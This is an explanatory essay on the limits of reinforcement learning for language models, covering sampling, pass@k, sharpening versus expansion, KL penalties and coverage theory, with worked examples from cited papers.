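# Can a learning system exceed its training data? How sampling limits reinforcement learning

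## What does it mean to exceed the training data?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and AI companies now use it to make language models (the programs behind chatbots) better at mathematics and coding.

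The method's obvious weakness is that a program can only earn a score for something it has tried. Many researchers conclude that reinforcement learning cannot carry a system far beyond its starting point, which for a language model is mostly text that humans wrote. Others point to the Go programs, which play moves that nobody taught them. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but people also use the word "exceed" for at least four different achievements. A language model that answers maths problems can illustrate nearly all the terms needed to distinguish them.

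### A model as a spread of probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a problem x is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with a special token at the end to mark that the response stops. This is why *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model simply as a probability distribution over strings of symbols. Asked for 17 × 24, the model does not look up a stored answer. It spreads probability over all the responses it could write, some of which end in 408 and many of which don't.

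The first version of that spread comes from pretraining. The model reads an enormous amount of existing text, predicts each next token, and adjusts its internal numbers to give more probability to the token that came next. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) describes this as minimising the cross-entropy between the training data's distribution and the model's, which is lowest when the two match. This objective doesn't measure whether an answer is right. If a tenth of the worked solutions to some kind of problem drop a minus sign, a model that has learned its data perfectly will also drop the sign a tenth of the time.

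In sampling, software produces a response by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities for each draw. The software divides the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and the more likely token has about 98% at T = 0.1. Changing T can make the model's answers noticeably better or worse even though the model has learned nothing new.

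### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning the rule that gives a probability to each possible action is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model itself and an "action" is a response. The score is the reward. For maths problems a verifier can supply it: a program that compares the final answer with an answer key and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It goes round like this:

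1. Draw a prompt (a maths problem) from a collection.
2. Sample several responses, say eight, from the current policy.
3. Run the verifier on each.
4. Adjust the model so that the correct responses become more probable and the incorrect ones less.
5. Start again with the adjusted policy.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximising

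J(θ) = E over x ~ D of [ E over y ~ π_θ(· | x) of V(x, y) ]

where D is the distribution of prompts, π_θ is the policy with internal numbers θ, and V is the verifier. In words: the average score, over problems drawn from D and responses drawn from the model. Since the responses come from the model as it currently stands, this is on-policy learning. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which charges the policy for diverging from a reference model.

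That reference is often the base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning in question. The term covers models with different amounts of prior training. In their maths experiments, Yue and colleagues start from models with pretraining only, but for code they start from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares twenty pairs of models, all of which begin from "thinking" models that already write out long reasoning before they answer. How strong a claim "beyond the base model" is therefore depends on how much training came before.

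The formula for J contains two distributions. D determines which problems appear, and the policy determines which responses the model tries. If D contains only algebra problems, the model gets no practice at geometry, however good at it the model could become. Adding geometry problems with checkable answers fixes this. Once a system is in public use and learns from that use, its users choose the problems. The limit set by the policy is harder to remove. A hard problem can be in D throughout training while every sampled response to it fails. Adding more copies of that problem, or more problems like it, does not by itself add a correct solution to the samples.

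The same split applies to the people whose writing a model learns from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives each simulated expert one distribution for the topics they write about and another for what they write on each topic, since a lawyer comments on law more often than a non-lawyer does. The two distributions are separate in the maths example, but in games the first depends on the second, because a player's move affects which position comes up next.

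### Counting tries with pass@k

One sampled response is a poor guide to what a model can do. The usual remedy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response is right with probability p and the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem 1 time in 100, its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 tries all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.076, so its pass@256 is about 92%. The same model can therefore look almost unable to solve the problem or close to mastering it, depending on how many tries it gets.

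The measure comes from code generation, where unit tests (small automatic checks on a program's output) act as the verifier. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested an early coding model, Codex, on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The pass rate for single samples varied widely between problems, and on three of them it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, the chance that at least one of a hundred samples passes is about 39%.

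The true value of p is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of k-sized batches from those n samples that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct out of 200, it puts pass@100 at 75%, while the naive formula gives 63%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the method assumes a reasonably large n and independent draws. It therefore does not fit a model that reads its failed attempts before trying again.

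When scores are averaged over many problems, the model that does better at k = 1 can do worse at large k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. One model has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one try, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. But the first almost never solves one of the problems, so by the formula above the second is ahead from 11 tries on. By 100 tries it leads by nearly 100% to 70%. A claim that one model is better is therefore incomplete without a value of k. The sampling temperature matters too. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because higher temperatures give more varied tries.

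A large k also makes it more likely that a model succeeds by luck, at least in maths. Yue and colleagues warn that a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right final answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly would hit a given answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read a subset of the solutions by hand. Luck is less of a problem in code, because a guess rarely passes a full set of unit tests.

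### Why possibility is an empty test

One natural way to state the ceiling uses the base model's support, which is the set of responses to which it gives probability above zero. On this view, reinforcement learning moves probability around within the support but can never produce a response outside it.

For language models the statement is close to vacuous. The softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. As *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, a softmax-normalised model therefore gives nonzero probability to every string of tokens, including a correct proof of any provable theorem and every wrong proof. Even a model that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 300-token solution with probability 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, which is above zero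 but far too small to be useful.

(There is one wrinkle. Sampling software often discards unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the likeliest ones that together hold 95% of the probability. Some responses then do get exactly zero. But that zero comes from a setting in the software, and anyone can change it.)

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts the problems a model solves when sampled, rather than those it could possibly solve. A model's empirical support is the set of problems on which it produces at least one verified success within a stated number of samples, under a stated sampling procedure. Whether a problem enters this set depends partly on chance. If the model's success rate on a problem is s, the problem enters with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where n is the number of samples. The paper uses at most 8,192 samples for each maths problem. If all of them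 fail, the 95% upper bound on the base model's success rate is about 0.037%, or 1 in 2,700, which does not prove that the model cannot solve the problem.

The budget has to include response length as well as the number of tries, because a response that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer scores zero. Yang took physics and maths problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher than its base model at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The base model scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens, but at the tighter limit it scored 44% and the trained model scored 68%, which would have looked like a gap in ability.

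### Sharpening and expansion

With a fixed sampling budget, training might do two things. Sharpening makes successes that the base model could already sample more frequent, without adding newly solvable problems. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 60% only raises pass@256 from 92% to practically 100%. Expansion lets the model solve problems that the base model fails at the same large budget, as when it goes from no success in 8,192 tries to regular success. Training can do both at once on different problems. It can also make the model unable to solve problems that the base model could, which Wu and colleagues call shrinkage.

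Papers use "sharpening" and "discovery" inconsistently. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" to mean shifting a model towards the responses it is more certain of, with no outside verifier. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contrasts sharpening with discovery, but measures discovery as the share of word sequences that have not appeared before in training, which can be high even when a response solves nothing new.

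Small budgets manufacture expansion out of noise. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem 5% of the time, and a tester gives each of them eight tries. There is a 22% chance that only the first succeeds and a 22% chance that only the second does. Over a hundred such problems the tester would count some 22 "expansions" between a model and its own copy. Yang's measure deals with this by subtracting the mirror image, namely what the base scores on problems that the trained model missed eight times out of eight. (The published tests at large k mostly find sharpening, though people argue about how far that generalises.)

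### Four meanings of "exceed"

The weakest claim is that a system does better than the average demonstrator, where a demonstrator is anyone whose work it learned from. Testing this requires comparing the system's mean score with the demonstrators' mean score on the same problems. Under simple assumptions, imitation alone does not beat that average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given problem, a perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected score is also the average of theirs.

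Doing better than the best demonstrator is a stricter standard. Zhang and colleagues define it as earning a higher average reward on the test problems than the highest-scoring individual. Showing this requires a reliable figure for that individual's average reward, which nobody has for text scraped from the internet, so they trained on chess games from players below a chosen rating. But a model can meet this definition without giving any new answers. If one tutor gets all the algebra right and no geometry, and another does the reverse, each scores 50% on an even mix of problems. A model that takes its algebra from the first and its geometry from the second scores 100%, though every answer it gives is one that a tutor would have given.

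Another sense is expansion, which means solving problems that the base model could not solve within a stated sampling budget. This compares the system with an earlier version of itself rather than with a person. The evidence is a problem-by-problem comparison in which both models have the same prompts, sampling settings, token limit and verifier, and a large number of samples per problem (k). The comparison also needs a correction for wins that occur by chance, and some of the solutions should be read to weed out lucky guesses.

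The last meaning is finding something no human knew. Showing this requires an open question, a result that others can check (such as a formal proof or an algorithm whose speed anyone can measure), and specialists who have searched the literature for an earlier version. A benchmark with an answer key can't show it, because somebody had to know the answers to write the key.

None of these claims can substitute for another. A small model that learns long division after failing 8,192 attempts has expanded, although long division is not new to people. Suppose instead that a base model writes a correct proof of an open conjecture once in a million samples, and reinforcement learning raises the rate to one in ten. A tester who draws 8,192 samples from the base model would almost certainly record expansion, while one who draws ten million would record sharpening. The theorem would be new to mathematicians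 in either case.

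## Why would sampling set a ceiling on reinforcement learning?

On-policy learning updates the model using only its own latest responses. A correct response that the model did not write earns no reward, so the update contains no signal favouring it. The argument for a ceiling concludes that training can only reweight responses the model already produces, and that a model that never writes a correct proof will never learn to write one. The early steps closely follow how the algorithm works, but the conclusion is a much stronger claim, and the mathematics supports a weaker version of it.

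### From sampled responses to an update

Take one problem x and let p be the probability that the model's response passes the verifier:

p = Σ π(y | x) V(x, y), summed over all possible responses y.

Training has to find out how p changes as the model's internal numbers θ change. The verdict V doesn't depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

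∇p = Σ π(y | x) V(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ V(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

This is the policy gradient. Moving θ in the direction ∇log π(y | x) makes response y more probable. Every correct response contributes to the exact gradient in proportion to its probability. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, averages over a handful of samples. Failed samples contribute nothing, and each successful sample moves θ in the direction that makes that sample more probable.

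Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor, compares responses to the same problem with each other. It draws a group of G responses, scores them r₁ to r_G, and gives each one an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It then moves θ along the average of A_i ∇log π(y_i | x). If one response in 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The correct response gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

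If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct sample contributes no gradient under REINFORCE, GRPO or two related methods.

How often this happens depends steeply on p. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is about 56% when p is 5%, 1.6% when p is 0.1%, and 0.0016% when p is one in a million. In the last case, the trainer would need about 62,500 groups, or a million responses, for each success. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the extreme case by training a small model on 190 maths problems for which its 512 responses were either all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanish,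 so the model's updates come mostly from the KL penalty, which only keeps it near the reference model.

(An all-failed group doesn't have to be useless, since that depends on the formula for the advantage. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, test formulas that push down wrong responses even when the whole group is wrong. On arithmetic puzzles, a purely pretrained model that began at about 2.5% reached roughly 80% this way and 74% with GRPO. When they removed the weight on all-failed groups from one of these formulas, it did worse. But pushing down 16 wrong answers doesn't identify a right one. The probability goes to everything else the model might write, and on a hard problem most of that is wrong too. On a set of school maths problems, where another pretrained model started at 1.3%, Heckel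 and colleagues had to switch this signal off for the first 50 to 100 steps because the failures dominated the gradient.)

### How long a rare success takes to learn

A toy model shows how the delay depends on the starting point. Suppose that there are only two possible responses, right and wrong, and that a single score z sets the probability of the right one through the softmax, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent on p therefore moves z at a rate p(1 − p), and the resulting change in p picks up the same factor again:

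dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p comes from successes being rarely sampled, and the other from a softmax probability near zero barely moving when its score changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression, though it tracks the probability of the wrong response.

While p is small, this is nearly dp/dt = p², which gives 1/p(0) − 1/p(t) = t. The learning time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/p(0). With the learning rate set to 1, reaching a 50% success rate takes about 108 units of time from a start of 1%, about 1,013 from 0.1%, and about a million from one in a million. Halfway through the last run, after 500,000 units, the success rate would have risen only to two in a million, so anyone who stopped there would conclude that learning had reached a ceiling.

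Other update rules change the exponent. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, turns the squares in Rad and colleagues' equations into powers of 3/2, so the early phase takes time proportional to 1/√p. But that result assumes unlimited samples for each update. With groups of 16 and a success rate far below 1/16, nearly every group contains no successes, and the 1/p scaling returns. Heckel and colleagues find something similar for an update that limits how far the policy can move in one step. With equal weight on every problem, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p) per step, which is much faster, but they then count the samples needed to see a success, which restores the extra factor of p. Under any rule, the first success takes 1/p samples on average.

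*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) ran a real version of this experiment. Models from the Qwen family (open models made by Alibaba) were rewarded only for producing one exact line from a film. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, after a flat stretch of 40 steps. One that began at 0.48% reached 10%, and one that began at 0.31% reached 0.71%. A fourth did not produce the line in 10,000 samples before training, and it never produced it after training either. These results fit the 1/p account well, but they would also fit a hard ceiling somewhere below 1%, because in a run of limited length a model that is learning slowly can look the same as one that is stuck.

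### What the KL penalty permits

A KL penalty changes where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. The objective becomes

E[ V(x, y) ] − β × E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that the policy could be any distribution at all. At the best one, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so V(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref) has to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

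π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(V(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model succeeds with probability p₀, the optimum succeeds with probability

p* = p₀ e^(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(1/β)).

At β = 0.1, the odds of success go up by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A success rate of 1% becomes about 99.6%, one in a million becomes about 2%, and zero stays zero. No amount of further training on this objective will raise the 2%, but that cap comes from the penalty. Halving β to 0.05 turns one in a million into 99.8%. Keeping β at 0.1 and training to the optimum twice, with the first trained model as the reference for the second round, has the same effect.

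Wu and colleagues derive this optimum too, and point out that it multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, which is never below 1, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. The shrinkage they measured in real models must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as finite samples or the fact that a network can't adjust each response separately.

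### Can sampling create information?

A more abstract version of the ceiling argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. According to this theorem, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A model that samples from itself uses only its weights, the prompt and random noise, so on this view its samples can't contain any information about mathematics that wasn't already in the weights or the prompt.

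*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) takes up this objection for models that learn from human preferences, where people compare pairs of responses. An offline method trains the policy directly on those comparisons. An online method first trains a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then has the policy write new responses for the reward model to rank. The extra stage can lose information about the preferences but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues also prove that under ideal conditions (perfect optimisation, and reward models and policies that can represent equivalent things) the two methods have the same best policies.

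In practice the online method does better. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares online and offline training on writing summaries, with another language model judging the output against human-written summaries. A small model won 52.2% of comparisons after two rounds of offline training. It won 59.3% when the second round was online, with the same human data and the same number of update steps.

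Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that checking can be easier than generating. A simpler function takes fewer examples to learn, so the comparisons are enough to train a good checker even where they are too few to train a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then searches for responses that the checker rates highly. If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where checking is no easier, and they test this in two ways in the later version. In the first test, which used two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a hidden reference text. A good checker would have to know that text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The online round gave no gain, with a score of 0.354 before it and 0.352 after.

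I find the general point easiest to see with prime numbers.

The product of two large primes determines both of them, so factoring it adds no information in the theorem's sense. Factoring can still be beyond any computer, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to find an answer, and much of what people call discovery consists of doing that computation. This answers the information objection but doesn't solve the sampling problem, because even a perfect checker can approve a correct response only if the system produces one.

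When the verifier is a program that runs code or checks a proof, the objection is weaker still, because the verdict comes from outside the model. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information when the two outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 0.1%, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits, and at one in a million, about 0.00002 bits. Verifiers also make mistakes. In Rad and colleagues' model, the effect of these mistakes depends on how much more often the verifier passes correct responses than wrong ones. If that difference is positive, errors only slow learning. If it is zero, learning stops, and if it is negative, the model being trained gets worse.

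### Where the argument leaks

The ceiling argument treats the sampling distribution as fixed, but on-policy training replaces it after every update. Suppose a hard proof needs induction, which the model tries 1% of the time, and the rest of the proof goes right in 1% of those tries. The success rate is 1 in 10,000. If easier problems teach the model to try induction half the time, the rate on the hard proof rises to 1 in 200, although no one has yet rewarded a correct answer to it. (Self-play moves the sampler further, because the opponent changes too.)

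This example also relies on the network using the same internal numbers for every prompt. The two-outcome calculation gives each problem its own score, which real networks don't have. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how this sharing can help with problems that have several steps. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising each step to 70% takes that to 16.8%. At the original 30%, practising a single step produces a success about every three samples, compared with about every 400 for the whole problem.

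To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four synthetic algebraic systems and then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains tracked the product of the single-step success rates, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, they counted a problem as unsolvable if the model failed in all 128 samples, which is a lax standard. A model with a 0.24% success rate would succeed at least once in 128 tries about 27% of the time, and in 8,192 tries practically always. The case for expansion is stronger for longer chains. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 6 in a million to 2.8%, and at the lower rate even 8,192 samples would usually contain no success. Sharing can also do damage, and Wang and colleagues found that some skills got worse while the average improved.

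Partial rewards are another way to get a training signal when every attempt fails. A group of failed attempts gives no signal if they all score the same, but a verifier that gives credit for progress can score them differently. Clay and colleagues tried this on a single competition problem with an instruction-tuned model that solved it 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised that rate to 10.2%. When a second language model gave credit for reaching any of five parts of the solution, training raised it to 92.2%.

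They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour almost absent from the base model. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because about five of the 128 samples taken before training were already correct. It shows a large gain in speed on a problem the model could already sometimes solve. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it began at 0% and ended at 0% under both rewards, although its partial score rose to around 0.6. Whoever wrote the five-part scheme also had to know the solution, so some of the help came from outside the model.

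Outside help can also come through the prompt. A model that runs code gets the error message before it writes its next attempt, so it conditions on text it didn't produce. A trainer can similarly add a hint to a hard problem. As *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such additions change the distribution that the samples come from, and many methods that use them don't fully correct the gradient for the difference. A model that solves a problem with a hint may therefore still fail without it.

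### What a fixed ceiling would require

The premises do support a limit on speed. If a model starts with probability p of solving a problem, and it has only an all-or-nothing reward to learn from, learning takes on the order of 1/p samples. When p is small enough, collecting that many samples would take too long, so the model is effectively stuck.

A fixed ceiling needs more than a small p at the start. Someone who claims one has to show that p stays small throughout training, which means that practice on other problems doesn't raise it, that no partial score leads towards the solution, and that no one supplies hints or useful feedback. Alternatively, they can point to a KL penalty with a fixed reference and a fixed β, which does cap the result, at a level that the trainer chose. (Theorems on coverage make some of these conditions exact.)

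A model's initial behavior can also determine the outcome when rewards are plentiful. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a task in which a model must choose between two subtasks as it reasons. The model earns the reward every time if it always chooses the right subtask, and half the time if it always chooses the wrong one. If the base model rarely chooses correctly, a single correct choice brings no clear advantage, and training can reinforce the wrong habit until the model settles at a 50% success rate. Training longer does not help, because the model is at a local optimum.

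## What has been proved about coverage and the cost of learning?

A model that solves a problem with probability p needs about 1/p samples to succeed once. That figure applies when the model keeps sampling from its own policy, but a cleverer algorithm might find good responses some other way. Learning theorists have therefore asked how much the work required of any algorithm depends on coverage, the probability the starting model gives to good responses.

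### Concentrability and learning from fixed data

An older version of the question concerns programs that learn only from records, such as a program that learns a board game from a fixed set of recorded games without playing any itself. If good play leads to positions the recorded players almost never reached, the program has little evidence about what to do there.

Concentrability measures this mismatch. Let d(s) be the probability that a policy is in state s (here, a board position) at a given step, and let μ(s) be the probability that the data has that state at the same step. The concentrability coefficient C is the largest value of d(s)/μ(s). If a policy reaches some position in half its games and the data contains it in one game in 1,000, C is at least 500. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in the field, gives the standard definition, which takes the maximum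 over every policy the learner might choose, because the best one isn't known in advance.

A small C guarantees that accuracy on the data carries over to play. If a predictor makes an error e(s) in state s, and errors are never negative, then

Σ d(s) e(s) = Σ [d(s)/μ(s)] μ(s) e(s) ≤ C × Σ μ(s) e(s).

So the average error in play is at most C times the average error on the data. With C = 500, an average error of 0.0001 on the data means at most 0.05 in play.

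This still doesn't guarantee that the program can learn. Programs often estimate a position's value from the values of the positions that follow, so errors can build up over a long game. Many proofs therefore also assume Bellman completeness, which means that if the program can represent some estimate of the values at one step, it can also represent the values that this estimate implies one step earlier. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this assumption strange, because giving the program one more function can make it false. But with fixed data, some assumption beyond concentrability is needed, because theorists have found cases where the data covers everything and the program can represent the correct values, yet no algorithm learns from a reasonable number of examples.

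A learner that plays its own games can gather better data, but only if it can reach the useful positions. The blog post reports an impossibility result for learners that have only a set of candidate policies. Such a learner can't in general discover a distribution with good coverage, even when one exists, so someone has to supply it. For a language model, pretraining provides much of this coverage.

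### A lower bound on sampling

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, adapt the ratio to language models. Their coverage coefficient is

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y,

where π_ref is the reference model and π* is the best policy under a KL penalty of size β. In the earlier example of a problem that the reference model solves one time in a million, C_cov is about 998,000 at β = 0.05, close to 1/p. It is only about 21,600 at β = 0.1, where the penalty caps the success rate at about 2%. For rewards between 0 and 1 it can never exceed e^(1/β).

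Foster and colleagues count separately how many responses the algorithm samples and how many it submits for a reward. Rewards can be more expensive to obtain than samples, for instance when people do the judging. Earlier work had found an algorithm whose number of reward queries doesn't depend on coverage. It seeks out informative responses, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

Their theorem explains why that might be hard. Any algorithm in their framework either asks for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses, or makes a number of sampling queries of at least the order of

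min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov },

where d is the number of features that the trainable part of the model uses. Coverage can be unnecessary for economising on rewards and still set the amount of computation.

In the proof, a single prompt has one good response, and the learner doesn't know which it is. Each model that the learner could train corresponds to a direction in d-dimensional space, and the learner may sample from any of these models, not only from the reference model. But a model has a reasonable chance of producing the good response only if its direction nearly matches the right one. The learner can either try one direction after another, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from the reference model until the good response turns up by chance, which takes about C_cov samples.

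How much this says about real training depends on the assumptions. The trainable models all have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β),

where the features φ stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights θ. This resembles training the last layer of a network and freezing the rest, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can change the features too. The theorem also concerns the worst case: some problem is this hard, while one with useful partial scores might be much easier. And it guarantees little when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1 the middle term is only e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.05 it is about 22,000.

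A matching algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the reference model but obtains rewards only for pairs that differ in a way earlier pairs didn't cover. It fits a reward model to those rewards, uses it to filter further samples, and repeats. The number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov, while the number of rewards doesn't depend on it. The result is the reference model with a learned filter attached, which finds good responses but can still need about C_cov samples for each new answer.

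Exploring one step at a time can take far fewer samples than sampling whole solutions. Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions, and the model gets each one right half the time. The model writes the whole solution about once in a million tries, but at each step the probability of the right choice only has to double. Foster and colleagues prove that when an algorithm restarts from partial responses, the number of samples it needs can depend on this step-level coverage rather than on coverage of whole responses, provided that the best policy has a suitable step-by-step form.

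### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, and developers often use cross-entropy to compare pretrained models. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage better predicts what a model can do later. Its test case is Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a perfect verifier, the success rate of Best-of-N is pass@N.

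They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = the probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where π is the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ is the trained model. It is the share of the data's responses to which the model gives less than about 1/N of the probability they had in the data. Smaller is better. The KL divergence from π to π̂, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. An average can hide the cases that matter when a model gets many tries.

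In an invented example, every response in the data is correct. Model A gives each correct response 1/148 of its probability in the data and puts the rest on incorrect responses, so its KL divergence is 5. Model B matches the data exactly on 90% of problems, but on the other 10% it gives each correct response only e⁻³⁰ of its probability in the data. Its KL divergence is 3, so it has the lower cross-entropy. With one try per problem, B solves 90% of the problems and A solves 0.7%. With 1,000 tries, A solves 99.9% and B still solves 90%.

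Cross-entropy becomes even less informative as responses get longer. Small errors add up over a response, so a divergence of 0.01 per token becomes 10 over 1,000 tokens. The general bound linking coverage to divergence is Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e). For this bound to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% when the divergence is 10, N would have to be around e¹⁰⁰⁰. Chen and colleagues also construct a simple family of models for which training on n responses of length H leaves a divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%.

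Training by likelihood controls coverage better than it controls KL divergence. Each time a model gives a training response less than 1/N of its proper probability, it loses at least ln N in log-likelihood, so a model that does this often can't be the one that fits the data best. The model can still fail to cover responses that are missing from the training data. If an outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, then 1,000 examples will miss it about 90% of the time, and a model that counts frequencies will give it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model fails to cover only 0.01% of responses from the data distribution. For models with a fixed number of linear features, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage failures shrink roughly as 1/n and depend on response length only logarithmically.

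(The theorem applies to the model that fits the data best. They also show that plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example, can leave coverage that gets worse in proportion to length. Rescaling the size of each update removes the problem.)

The experiments use an artificial task of reasoning about graphs. KL divergence kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage hardly changed.

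The proof assumes that the model can match the data distribution and that the data contains good responses at a reasonable rate. If a tenth of the data's responses are correct, the guarantee on failures weakens by a factor of ten. Nobody can directly measure the coverage profile of ordinary text, because that requires knowing the true probability of each response. The theorem is also about Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model between samples, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

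### Adding and removing coverage by hand

Clay and colleagues tested the principle directly on reinforcement learning in the film-quote experiment. They used the unmodified models already described and two altered versions of each, one with extra supervised training that raised the probability of the quote and one with training that suppressed it. They then trained every version with the same all-or-nothing reward. The percentages are the shares of 10,000 samples that contained the quote before and after reinforcement learning.

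| Model | Quote made likelier | Unmodified | Quote suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size didn't decide the outcome, since the largest model learned nothing in its unmodified form, while the smallest reached 92.5% after being given a start of 8%. These results compare versions of the same model, so they are better evidence that coverage causes success than a comparison of unrelated models would be. However, training a model to avoid a sentence may also make that sentence harder to relearn, so coverage may not be the only difference between the versions.

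The unmodified 1.7B model improved twentyfold, according to Clay and colleagues' table, although they write that it failed entirely. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, which gives credit for getting close to the quote, the same model reached nearly 50%.

### Good coverage can disappear

A model can also start with good coverage and lose it. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage as the average number of tries a model needs to produce a best possible response. They construct a problem in which the base model needs an average of at most six tries, so best-of-N would solve it almost immediately, but REINFORCE can take exponentially many steps.

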